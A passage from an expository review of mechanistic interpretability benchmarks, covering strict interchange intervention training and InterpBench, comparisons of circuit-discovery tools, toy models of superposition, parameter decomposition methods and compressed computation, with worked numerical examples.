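These swaps can distinguish algorithms that always return the same answers. Take the addition of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, an example from Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*. A network could add *a* and *b* first, or *b* and *c* first. Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 10, 20, 30. Both algorithms return 6 on the base, but they give different results when the intermediate sum comes from the source:

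| Algorithm | Intermediate sum on the base | Intermediate sum on the source | Output on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* first, then *c* | 3 | 30 | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| *b* + *c* first, then *a* | 5 | 50 | 50 + 1 = 51 |

Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned this test into a training objective in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), uses two models. The high-level model H carries out the intended algorithm, and its weights or code stay fixed. The low-level model L is the network they train. A map Π assigns each variable V of H to one or more components of L. Training makes the same swap in both models and penalises any difference between their outputs:

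IIT loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) )

The loss is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy for categories or squared error for numbers. If H adds *a* and *b* first, then L must output 33 after the swap in the table, and an output of 51 raises the loss. A separate behaviour loss compares L's output when nothing is swapped with the correct answer.

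### The gap in IIT and the strictness loss

IIT only swaps components of L that have a counterpart in H. Gupta and colleagues point out that the remaining components can still take part in the computation. Their example is a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. To put numbers on this, suppose the circuit's node outputs 3*x*, the second node outputs *x* + 2 and the third outputs −*x*. The network adds the three, which gives 3*x* + 2 for every *x*. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the swaps work out as follows:

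| Node swapped | Sum | Output | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 3 − 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Circuit node | 15 + 3 − 1 | 17 | 17 |
| Second node | 3 + 7 − 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third node | 3 + 3 − 5 | 1 | 5 |

IIT checks only the first two rows, so this network gets a perfect score. But the second and third nodes both carry information about *x* that affects the output, and the second also supplies the 2 that H's algorithm adds. If a circuit-discovery tool correctly returned all three nodes, the answer key would mark its result as an error.

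Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, and call the result strict IIT, or SIIT. It swaps a component U that has no counterpart in H and penalises the network if its output departs from y_b, the correct answer for the base:

Strictness loss = Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss( y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, U) )

In the example, the last two rows would each have a squared error of 16, so training would push the second and third nodes to stop passing on information about *x*.

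The strictness loss still lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant. If the second node always output 2 and the third always output 0, every swap would give the required result and the loss would be zero. But setting the second node's output to zero would change the network's answer from 5 to 3.

### How InterpBench is built

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to make the 86 transformers in InterpBench. For 85 of them, the high-level model is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a RASP program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from *TracrBench*. The tasks include spotting spam keywords, removing consecutive duplicates, and the x-counting task from the previous section.

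The trained transformers are small but have more components than their circuits need. They have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled versions usually have one or two. Each layer of the compiled model maps to the same layer of the trained one, and each compiled head maps to a randomly chosen head in that layer. The answer key specifies which heads and MLPs matter, but not how a head uses its queries, keys and values, which SIIT doesn't constrain. When Gupta and colleagues score a tool, they count a whole head as found if the tool returns its query, key or value input.

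The remaining model has six layers of four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. It follows a simplified, three-step circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). A duplicate-token step finds where a repeated name first occurred, an S-inhibition step copies that name, and a name-mover step raises the scores of all the other names. Each step maps to an entire layer, so the model cannot be used to test whether a tool picks the right head within a layer. The simplified circuit also leaves out the negative and backup heads that make the original circuit in GPT-2 small hard to recover.

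Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models, which they used for their experiments, until each reached 100% on two measures. The first is how often L matches H when both undergo the same swap, and the second is how often L's output stays the same when a component outside the circuit is swapped. Training a model typically took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. Many of the 69 models they added later fall slightly short of 100%. For example, a model that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.6% on the second measure.

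The benchmark is less varied than its number of models suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits of the 84 InterpBench models they counted as derived from RASP programs, and found that 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. Many of the tasks apply a function such as a sine, a square root or a cube to each number separately, which Tracr does with a lookup table in an MLP. The MLPs in these networks compute different functions, but a tool that looks for connections has the same ones to find in each network. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks in an earlier release and concluded that some did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, including the x-counter and removing consecutive duplicates.

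### Checking that the circuit is there

Gupta and colleagues measured each node's effect as how often the output was wrong after they swapped that node. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted an output as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. Models trained with IIT alone failed the check because nodes outside the circuit often had large effects. In the 16 main SIIT models, no node outside the circuit had an effect above 9%, and nearly all had zero effect.

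The result is much less clear for GPT-2 small and its IOI circuit, which was found by hand. Nodes in that circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for the others, and some nodes outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. These averages exclude the first MLP, which had an effect of 99.9% but which Wang and colleagues had not studied. In the SIIT model for IOI, nodes in the circuit had effects between 48% and 100%, and no node outside it had an effect above 0.1%.

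Since SIIT trains on swaps, a network might pass a test with swaps but fail one with other kinds of ablation. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. They also ablated all the outside nodes at once and measured how accurate the circuit was by itself. The table shows five of the 16 models:

| Task | Largest effect of one outside node: swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy with all outside nodes mean-ablated |
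|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of open brackets minus fraction of closed ones | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Copying the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Detecting spam keywords | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Odd or even word length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Mean ablation of single nodes gives the same results as the swaps, but zero ablation does not. In half of the 16 models, zeroing at least one node outside the circuit had an effect. In the bracket model, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of the outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit's nodes changed nothing, while zeroing one outside node changed 10% of the outputs.

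Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean their circuits "are not entirely true", but they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Nodes that contribute the same value on every input would produce this pattern, as they did in the Tracr circuit that Miller and colleagues examined. Most of the nodes outside the circuit that have large effects under zero ablation vary little across inputs, which fits that explanation, but Gupta and colleagues could not explain the few that vary more. Either way, grading a tool that uses zero ablation against these circuits would be unfair.

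The last column of the table is harder to explain away. In the copying model, no outside node had an effect above 1% when swapped or mean-ablated alone, but mean-ablating all of them together reduced accuracy to 63%. The same ablation reduced the x-counter's accuracy to zero, partly because an answer had to be within 0.05 of the correct value. Accuracy would still be only 29% with a tolerance of 0.1 and 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is wide for a task where every correct answer is between 0 and 1.

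Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many nodes at once produces activations unlike any in training, a problem that also affects ordinary networks. Alternatively, the nodes outside the circuit may jointly do some of the computation. The training procedure swapped the activation of one outside node at a time, so it penalised reliance on any single node but not reliance on several together. Swapping all the outside nodes at once would help separate these explanations, because each node would receive an activation that it produces on some input.

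The answer key can also include nodes that do nothing. In the copying model, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping or mean-ablating at least one node in the prescribed circuit had no measurable effect. A tool that relies on swaps would correctly omit that node but score lower for it.

### Several circuits in one MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also worried about swapping nodes one at a time. They speculated that two outside heads could each help the network while the other was swapped. Their revised procedure selects each outside node with a probability of 50% and swaps all the selected nodes together, so the network cannot rely on any particular node being intact. They also combined the three losses into one, whereas the original procedure updated the weights for each loss in turn. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later models but not for the 16 main ones in the table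 above.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso mainly wanted to make networks suitable for testing sparse autoencoders. Each InterpBench model performs a single task and has too few features to need superposition, so they trained transformers in which several circuits run through the same MLP, hoping that single neurons would come to respond to unrelated things. They wanted this to arise through gradient descent rather than force it by assigning different computations to overlapping directions in the MLP.

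They designed circuits for four tasks by hand:

- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced
- deciding whether a string has more left than right brackets
- removing consecutive duplicates
- removing every token that has already appeared

The researchers first trained each circuit into its own transformer to make sure a transformer could implement it. They then combined tasks by starting every input with a token that identified the task and assigning a spare attention head to read that token. The circuits could share MLPs but not attention heads.

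Combining tasks complicated the swaps, because a swap can change the task identity without changing the rest of the input. The bracket task might then receive the letter "c". Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary.

Nearly all random strings of brackets are unbalanced, so a network trained on them could be about 99% accurate by always answering "unbalanced". The answer would then almost never change after a swap, so the swaps would reveal little about the circuit. The training set is therefore more even, combining balanced strings with strings that fail for different reasons. Some of the unbalanced strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but close one before opening it, while others leave a bracket open at the end.

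Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the models but did not have time to check whether individual neurons had several meanings, or to train sparse autoencoders on them. They also note that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, the fault could lie with either the autoencoder or SIIT. SIIT controls what information passes through an MLP but not which directions represent it, so it provides ground truth for circuits, not features.

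### Five circuit-discovery tools on 16 models

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare ACDC with four other tools. Two of these are versions of Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts of a model to switch off. The original version switches off nodes, and the edgewise version switches off individual connections.

The fourth tool, edge attribution patching (EAP), avoids running a separate ablation for each connection. It estimates the effect of replacing a connection's activation *a* with the corrupted activation *a′* as

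(*a′* − *a*) · *g*,

where *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation moves away from *a*. A few passes through the network provide the estimates for all connections at once. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) uses the average gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted runs, ten in this comparison.

The two estimates can differ greatly when the network's response is nonlinear. Suppose an output measure is 0 for activations below 0.4, rises steadily to 1 at an activation of 0.6, and stays there. Replacing the clean activation of 1 with the corrupted activation of 0 lowers the measure by 1. The response is flat at the clean activation, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates no effect. If EAP-IG uses ten evenly spaced points between the two activations, two fall on the slope, where the gradient is 5, and eight fall on the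 flat parts, where it is 0. Multiplying the average gradient of 1 by the activation change of −1 gives the correct estimate of −1.

Gupta and colleagues scored each tool by its AUROC over connections. Their effect size is the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other tool's score on a randomly chosen model, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treat values above 0.71 as large.

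| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing (nodes) | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork Probing (edgewise) | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat the original Subnetwork Probing. Earlier tests on a few compiled programs and hand-found circuits had not established this. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Part of its lead over the original Subnetwork Probing probably comes from converting node scores into connections, since the edgewise version came much closer. The effect size between ACDC and the edgewise version was 0.541, below the 0.56 that Gupta and colleagues use as the threshold for even a small effect, so their conclusion that ACDC is "substantially better" than both versions is too strong.

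In the table, ACDC's difference from edgewise Subnetwork Probing is significant, but its slightly larger difference from EAP-IG is not. This is probably because the effect size is calculated without regard to which scores come from the same model, while the p-values appear to come from a test that compares the tools model by model. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but an unpaired test on 16 models could not give a p-value of 0.028 for an effect as small as 0.541, and the p-values match an exact paired test. Edgewise Subnetwork Probing therefore seems to have done worse than ACDC fairly consistently, but by small margins.

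### Small gradients and other advantages

Gupta and colleagues investigated why Subnetwork Probing and EAP did worse and found that the gradients in SIIT models were very small. They suspect that training the models to 100% accuracy on both kinds of swap caused this. Once a network gives the right answer with near certainty, small changes to its activations barely affect the loss, much like the flat part of the response in the example above. A language model can rarely be certain of the next token, so its gradients may not shrink as much. If so, some of ACDC's advantage is specific to this benchmark.

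Small gradients do not necessarily make EAP's ranking worse, though. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, EAP would rank the connections in the same order and its AUROC wouldn't change. It does worse only if gradients shrink more on some important connections than on unimportant ones, or become so small that numerical error dominates. Small gradients would affect Subnetwork Probing more directly, because its penalty on size would outweigh the weak gradients from its accuracy term. The good results for EAP-IG fit the explanation, because it also uses gradients but takes them from points where the response may be steeper.

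ACDC may have another advantage on this benchmark, because SIIT trains nodes outside the circuit to have no effect under almost the same operation that ACDC uses to test connections. The benchmark therefore satisfies ACDC's assumptions unusually well.

In a later comparison, Tan and colleagues reran all five tools on 15 InterpBench models and one of their own, and found that EAP performed much closer to the others. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC, and EAP's median was just below 0.946. When they built the ROC curves from every possible threshold instead of ten fixed circuit sizes, ACDC came first. Because the models and scoring differ from those in the original comparison, the new results do not refute the small-gradient explanation. But they make it unwise to choose between the leading tools by their ranking on this benchmark.

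### Finding circuits by regression

A newer tool, CircuitLasso, dispenses with both interventions and gradients through the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record the activations of all components on a set of inputs. They then try to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a linear regression that penalises every nonzero coefficient. In symbols, they choose the matrix A that minimises

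‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁,

where X holds the recorded activations, ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They fix the coefficients for any influence of a later component on an earlier one at zero. The nonzero coefficients that remain indicate the circuit's connections.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on the 16 main InterpBench models and the IOI model, counting both missed and spurious connections as errors. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per model, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16 seconds per model, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for EAP. A nonlinear version averaged 2.84 errors but was slower than EAP-IG in most cases. Yin and colleagues describe CircuitLasso as equally accurate and more efficient.

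The accuracy is equal, but it is low for all three tools. Leaving out the IOI model, the circuits are tiny, and nine of the 16 have only two connections. A tool that returned nothing would therefore miss an average of 3.31 connections per model, which is hardly worse than EAP's average of 3.08 errors:

| On the 16 main models | Missed connections | Spurious connections | Total errors | Share of the circuit found |
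|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 | 30% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.34 | 40% |
| Returning no connections | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 | 0% |

Missed connections make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. Yin and colleagues consider spurious connections more serious in practice, but on a two-connection circuit, missing one connection omits half of the explanation. On the model that labels a sequence of numbers as increasing, decreasing or constant, all three tools missed the whole circuit and returned two spurious connections.

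Yin and colleagues developed CircuitLasso mainly to find connections between the features of sparse autoencoders. A layer can have tens of thousands of these features, so intervening on them can take a great deal of computation. InterpBench cannot validate this use, because its models have too few features for an autoencoder to be informative. CircuitLasso can also connect features that occur together without one influencing the other. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and attribute it to sentences that contain both.

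### Learning from known circuits

Tan and colleagues used the known circuits to train a new tool that predicts which connections in a transformer belong to its circuit. The tool is a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input and passes information between neighbouring parts. For each connection, it receives the activations from a clean and a corrupted run, along with gradients. After training on some transformers, it predicts the circuits of others. This kind of training requires correct answers, which only designed networks can supply.

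The reason for using a graph is that connections can depend on one another. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes in a network's performance after ablating each of two connections alone, and δ₁₂ the change after ablating both. Their interaction is

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

If either of two connections is enough to produce the correct answer, ablating one has no effect, but ablating both makes the answer wrong. With performance measured from 0 to 1, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0 and δ₁₂ = −1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. A tool that tests each connection separately would give both a score of zero. A graph neural network can use information about both connections when it scores either one.

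To get more training data, Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 further programs from *TracrBench*. Only eight produced usable models. One program did not compile within the time limit, and 21 trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the weight of the strictness loss for each task, from 0.4 to 10, and found that its effect on training varied between tasks. SIIT may therefore need tuning for each new program, which would make the benchmark harder to expand.

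Tan and colleagues also had to remove duplicates and related tasks to keep near-copies of the test models out of the training data. This left 25 models for training, in only seven unrelated groups, and 16 for testing. On the test models, the graph neural network had a median AUROC of 0.946. When they removed the links that let connections exchange information, the median fell to 0.926, which suggests that the graph structure helps a little. They adapted a second method from a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It doesn't need known circuits for training, and it reached 0.950.

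These AUROC scores look better than the error counts for CircuitLasso, largely because AUROC is a lenient measure for small circuits, and the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the network's connections. Tan and colleagues also ran a test that let each tool select only as many connections as the true circuit contains. Under that limit, the graph neural network had a median precision of 53% and a median recall of 46%. ACDC and EAP had higher precision and recall, despite slightly lower AUROCs.

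The circuits that best matched the prescribed circuit were not always those that best preserved the network's behaviour. Both versions of Subnetwork Probing, which optimises for preserving behaviour, did better than the graph neural network on measures of behaviour. But the edgewise version was only about as good as the graph neural network at recovering the known connections, and the original version was worse.

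### Many networks with the same algorithm

Tracr produces a single set of weights for each program, whereas SIIT can also produce many networks with different weights from one prescribed algorithm. Sun and Toneva's test for equivalent mechanisms depended on this, because they needed many pairs of networks and had to know in advance whether the two networks in each pair used the same algorithm.

SIIT training fixes what information each prescribed component passes on, but the component can compute it in different ways. Networks labelled as having the "same algorithm" can therefore implement the prescribed circuit differently. For instance, two variants that sort a list could represent the same intermediate count along different directions, or calculate it with different neurons. Sun and Toneva want to match networks at the level of the algorithm, so these differences do not matter for their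 purpose, but they would matter to a researcher who wanted to know whether two networks represent the same features in the same way.

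## Small trained networks whose input features are known

To study how networks represent features, which SIIT leaves open, researchers train networks on data they generate from a fixed list of features. They therefore know exactly which features each input contains, but gradient descent determines which ones the network stores, in which directions, and how it computes with them. The networks are small enough for a person to inspect all the weights and try to work out what training produced. Much of the ground truth comes from this inspection, so it depends on the person's reasoning, which was probably wrong in at least one case.

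### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the standard example to find out whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. The network multiplies it by a matrix W, which squeezes it into *m* dimensions, and then tries to recover it with the same matrix transposed:

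h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of learned constants called biases. Column *i* of W, written W_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature *i*. The dot product W_i · W_j determines how much feature *j* affects the output for feature *i*.

In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance I_i that the experimenters assign to each feature:

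L = Σ over inputs Σ over features I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is store the *m* most important features at right angles and ignore the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions:

| Sparsity | What the trained network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | The two most important features, at right angles |
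| 80% | The four most important features, in two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five features, in a pentagon |

The loss on inputs with a single active feature explains much of this. If the active feature has the value 1, the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second measures the error from interference. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only positive interference adds error. Two features in opposite directions have a negative dot product, so when only one is active, the output for the other is correctly zero. The arrangement fails only when both are active and cancel out, which becomes rarer as sparsity rises.

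A network with two features and one dimension can drop either feature or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each option and found that the best one changes suddenly as sparsity and relative importance vary. Larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, settled into a few particular arrangements, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues think this geometry is probably at least partly specific to their model.

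Even a network this simple does not always represent every feature in its data. In the dense case above, three of the five are missing. A network can also merge features that occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three pairs, with the two features in each pair always active or inactive together. When the features were sparse, the network gave each its own direction. When they were dense enough, it stored only one direction per pair, roughly the sum of the two features. A tool that found three features in that network would be correct, although the data contain six.

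### Five features in a pentagon

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are 72° apart. Neighbours then have a dot product of cos 72°, about 0.31, and features two steps apart have a dot product of cos 144°, about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with the value 1, the network computes:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
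|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Output with no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Output with a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the output for the active feature. A bias of −0.31 also removes the positive interference from the neighbours, but it lowers the output for the active feature to 0.69. The bias still halves the squared error, from 0.19 to 0.10.

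Trained networks partly make up for the loss by lengthening the vectors. For example, with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, an active feature of strength 1 gives an output of exactly 1, and its neighbours still give 0. But a feature of strength 0.5 gives only 0.28, so no choice of length and bias is right for every strength.

Two active features can cause worse errors. Take the unit-length pentagon with a bias of −0.31, and suppose features 1 and 3 both have the value 1. Each reduces the other to 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, and the bias reduces this total of 0.62 to 0.31. The only nonzero output is therefore for a feature that is absent from the input. If each feature is active half the time, 81% of inputs contain two or more active features. If each is active 5% of the time, only 2% do, so these errors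 add little to the network's average loss.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used this model to test attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Most dictionary methods look for directions in a network's activations, but APD splits the weights themselves into a sum of components, each meant to be one mechanism. It trains the components to meet three criteria:

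- They add up to the original weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few layers and acts on few independent directions.

For the toy model, the correct answer has one component per feature. The component for feature *c* is a matrix with column *c* of W and zeros everywhere else. In the pentagon with unit-length vectors and a bias of −0.31, replacing W with only the first of these matrices still gives 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, because the bias had already removed the interference. The five matrices also add up to W, and each acts on a single direction.

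Braun and colleagues call these matrices reasonable candidates for the ground truth. This caution is appropriate because they derived the matrices from the same three criteria that APD optimises. If APD finds the matrices, that shows the optimisation works, but not that the criteria identify what people mean by a mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which introduces a successor method called adversarial parameter decomposition, similarly treats components with the required properties as good candidates for a network's mechanisms.

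APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps the top *k*, and trains those to reproduce the output. Someone has to choose *k* in advance, and APD found the right components only for a narrow range of settings. It was especially brittle with five features in two dimensions, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the heavy interference. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced APD with SPD, which needs no *k*. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which read from one direction and write to one direction. For every piece and every input, a small network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact and a piece with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed. It trains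 the pieces to keep the output the same despite this weakening, and penalises high values of *g*.

Both papers score a decomposition by comparing each column of W with the same column of the component that matches it best. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and the length ratio is 1 if they are equally long:

| | Cosine, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Length ratio | Cosine, 40 features in 10 dimensions | Length ratio |
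|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD found the right directions to within about 4 or 5 degrees, but its components were 7% to 11% too short. SPD was nearly exact on both measures.

A single undivided copy of W would get a perfect 1 on both scores, so the scores don't by themselves show that APD separated the features. The evidence for that comes from plots of APD's components, each of which contains essentially one column of W. SPD's cosine is more informative because its pieces are rank-one matrices. The columns of a rank-one matrix all lie along one line, while the columns of the pentagon lie along five different lines, so SPD needs at least five pieces to match them all.

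Bushnaq and colleagues also made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between W and Wᵀ. Dictionary methods tend to split such a layer into more features as the dictionary grows. A two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces, so the correct answer for the five-feature model is five pieces for W and two for the identity. SPD had 20 pieces available for each matrix and used five for W and two for the identity, leaving the rest close to zero. In the larger model, it also found the expected 40 pieces for W and 10 for the identity. APD failed on this variant.

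### Compressed computation

These models store features and retrieve them, but a network also has to compute with them. Braun and colleagues therefore built a second model, which was meant to compute more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1, and the correct output for each is

y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i).

A fixed random matrix assigns each input x_i a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the transpose of the matrix maps the stream to the outputs. The stream carries each x_i to the output without the MLP, so the MLP seemingly only has to supply 100 ReLU functions.

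The obvious way to use 50 neurons is to devote each to one function and ignore the other 50 functions. The squared error then averages 1/6 when an ignored input is active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an average error of about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs roughly alike. Many neurons contributed to several functions, which looked like computation in superposition.

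Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition". Computation in superposition should depend on the inputs being sparse, and they suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than it should. They still described the network as computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. They also included it among their models with known mechanisms, as did Bushnaq and colleagues.

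The MLP's input weights should split into one component per input feature. APD found roughly these components, but they were too weak, and some also handled part of a second feature. SPD found 100 components that used the neurons in nearly the same way as the original network.

The two methods disagreed about the output weights. APD split them into about 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD found 50 pieces that were active together on almost every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted as a single mechanism. They had been unsure which result to expect, but afterwards they judged SPD's more accurate because it reproduced the network's computation more cleanly, and they blamed APD's on a poor choice of *k*. When they set SPD's penalty too high, it also split the output weights into roughly one piece per feature, but it reproduced the outputs badly. Their judgement is plausible,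 but the correct answer for the output weights was not known independently of SPD, the tool under test.

### A quirk of the training set-up

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues raised a more serious problem in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026, first released in 2025). They argued that the network's advantage came from a side effect of the random matrix.

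Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, but not exactly. The dot product of two of them is typically about 0.03 in size, positive or negative. When the network reads input *i* from the residual stream, it therefore also picks up about 3% of every other active input. The correct outputs contain no such leakage, so the MLP has to cancel it as well as supply the ReLU functions. The MLP's actual target is

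ReLU(x_i) + Σ_j M_ij x_j,

where the mixing matrix M contains the dot products of the random directions with their signs reversed, and zeros on the diagonal.

One would expect this additional job to make the task harder, but it can make it easier. Take a much smaller case with two inputs, only one of them active at a time, and a single neuron. Without mixing, the targets are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). With a mixing strength of 0.3, they are ReLU(x₁) + 0.3x₂ and ReLU(x₂) + 0.3x₁. The neuron can serve one input only, or respond to both and add the same amount to both outputs. With the best output weights for each strategy, the average squared errors are:

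| | Neuron serves one input | Neuron serves both |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Mixing of 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.056 |

Sharing the neuron helps only with mixing, because a positive value of either input should then raise both outputs. A single neuron that raises both is therefore close to right whichever input is positive, and it beats 0.083 without computing two separate ReLU functions.

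Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern in the full-sized model. They trained the MLP directly on the target above so they could vary M. With M at zero, the network did no better than the simple strategy of handling half the inputs. As they increased M, the error fell almost linearly, and it rose again only when M was large.

Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection might only help the network find a good solution during training. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then removed the mixing and continued training. The error immediately rose to the level of the simple strategy or above, so the solution itself depends on the mixing. The directions that the 50 neurons used also lay mostly among the 50 directions that M amplifies most.

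The "probably" in their title is fair, because they did not fully reverse-engineer the network. They constructed weights from the mixing matrix alone, without training. These weights beat the simple strategy and showed a similar pattern of errors, but they did not do as well as the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

The researchers knew all 100 input features and the exact function the network was supposed to compute, but they didn't know how the network used those features and could not have learned this from the training data. The test on the input weights could not have shown it either. Each input reaches the neurons through its own set of weights, so dividing the weights by input gives roughly one active component per active feature, whatever the neurons compute. APD and SPD could therefore pass that test whether the network computes 100 functions or takes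 advantage of leakage. Their results show that the components matched the network's weights, but not that each component was the mechanism for a separate function.

### A replacement that does use superposition

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed the model to make it do what people had thought the original did. They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

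The fourth power changes which strategy is best. Suppose one network has no error on half its outputs and an error of 1 on the rest, while another has an error of 0.7 on all of them. Their mean squared errors are nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Their mean fourth-power errors are 0.50 and 0.24, so the network that spreads its errors evenly does clearly better. When trained on squared error, the new model still learned to handle half the inputs and ignore the others. When trained on the fourth power, it handled all 100 about equally well, although it had only 50 neurons and no mixing to exploit.

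In the resulting network, each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Codewords overlap only slightly. The output weights approximately invert the input weights, so they recover an input from the neurons in its codeword. As a check, the researchers placed the activations from one input on the codeword neurons of another. The largest output then corresponded to the second input, so the network identifies an input by which neurons are strongly active rather than by their exact activations.

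They also rebuilt the network from their explanation. Given the codewords, they needed only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for neurons outside it, and an overall scale for the output. This version had about 1.1 times the trained network's loss, and versions with hand-designed codewords had about 1.1 to 1.2 times that network's loss.

The rebuilt networks provide stronger evidence than was available for the original model, since an explanation that misses the main mechanism is unlikely to come so close. The remaining gap comes from variations in individual weights that the researchers only partly understand. They intend to use the model to test APD, SPD and other tools. A fair test would have to allow for that gap, because a decomposition that disagrees with the three-number description might reflect real structure that the description leaves out.

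### Transcoders that give the right output for the wrong reason

A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by fixing the target's mechanism and training only the tool. Olah (2025) did this to test transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, using as few active features as possible. It serves as a substitute for the layer's computation, but it can predict the output correctly while computing it differently from the layer.

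The target layer returns the absolute value of each input, which takes two neurons per input:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

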